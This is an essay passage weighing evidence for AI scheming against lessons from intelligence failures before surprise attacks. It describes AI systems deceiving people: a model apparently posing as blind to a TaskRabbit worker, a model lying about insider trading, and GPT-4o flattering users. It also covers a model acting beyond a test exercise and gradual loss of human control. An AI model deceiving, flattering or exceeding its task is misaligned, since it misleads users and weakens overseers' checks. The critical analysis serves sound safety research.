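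Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, is prone to this sort of bias. They compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace went through hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

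Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes and lack of proper comparisons in research on AI scheming. They note that much of it comes from a close-knit group who already expected very powerful AI soon. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would help. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing.

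In other experiments, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs, then reported it as scheming when it did something unethical. The model may have been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also question some claims about evaluation awareness. In one study, models could sort transcripts into tests and ordinary conversations, but this does not show that a model knows when it is being tested.

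One good reply is that an artificial experiment can show that something is possible, even if it doesn't show how common it is. A team that observed a model lying about insider trading called its single example "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen. Another good reply is that in AISI's later tests of Mythos 5, nobody had asked the model to go beyond the exercise, its actions affected real people, and AISI could say how often this happened.

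But those tests do not prove that the model was scheming, because it may have been pursuing the assigned task too aggressively. The four incidents Anthropic found are even more ambiguous. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress this error was the best explanation, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that statement.

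Summerfield and colleagues want control groups and clear predictions because they think the risk deserves serious study. These would also help expose the opposite bias, where a company wrongly predicts good behaviour.

### Where the comparison with the wars fails

In both wars, the attack proved the prevailing conception wrong on a known date. By mid-afternoon on 6 October 1973, anyone could see that Aman had been wrong. There may be no such day for AI. Bollinger and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which people find an AI agent useful, check its work less and less, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. An estimate that the risk is low could become steadily less accurate for years without any event showing that it was wrong.

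AI developers also get feedback far more often than Aman did. Aman could test its theory against Egypt's behaviour only a few times, while OpenAI learned within a weekend that it had been wrong about GPT-4o. Frequent feedback helps most with common problems that users can see. A model could behave well in a billion ordinary conversations and badly in the rare situation where it could do great damage. Until that situation arose, people would gain confidence from the model's good record, much as Aman did when the May 1973 alert ended quietly.

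Money also matters more for AI companies than it did for Zeira, who had his reputation at stake but did not sell his estimates. An AI company that finds its own model unsafe may have to delay a product, though it also has a commercial reason to find faults before its customers do. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics by listing safety measures that he said had been commercially costly, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations forced the company to adopt the measures in several cases.

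The largest difference is that Hitler and Sadat were adversaries who intended to deceive, and it is doubtful that AI developers face one. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism, although he takes the incidents seriously. If a model has no hidden aims, its developers need not suspect it of faking good results, and better engineering may be enough. But test results can mislead even when nobody intends them to. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved, so the model did well in a user trial by flattering people, which nobody had planned.
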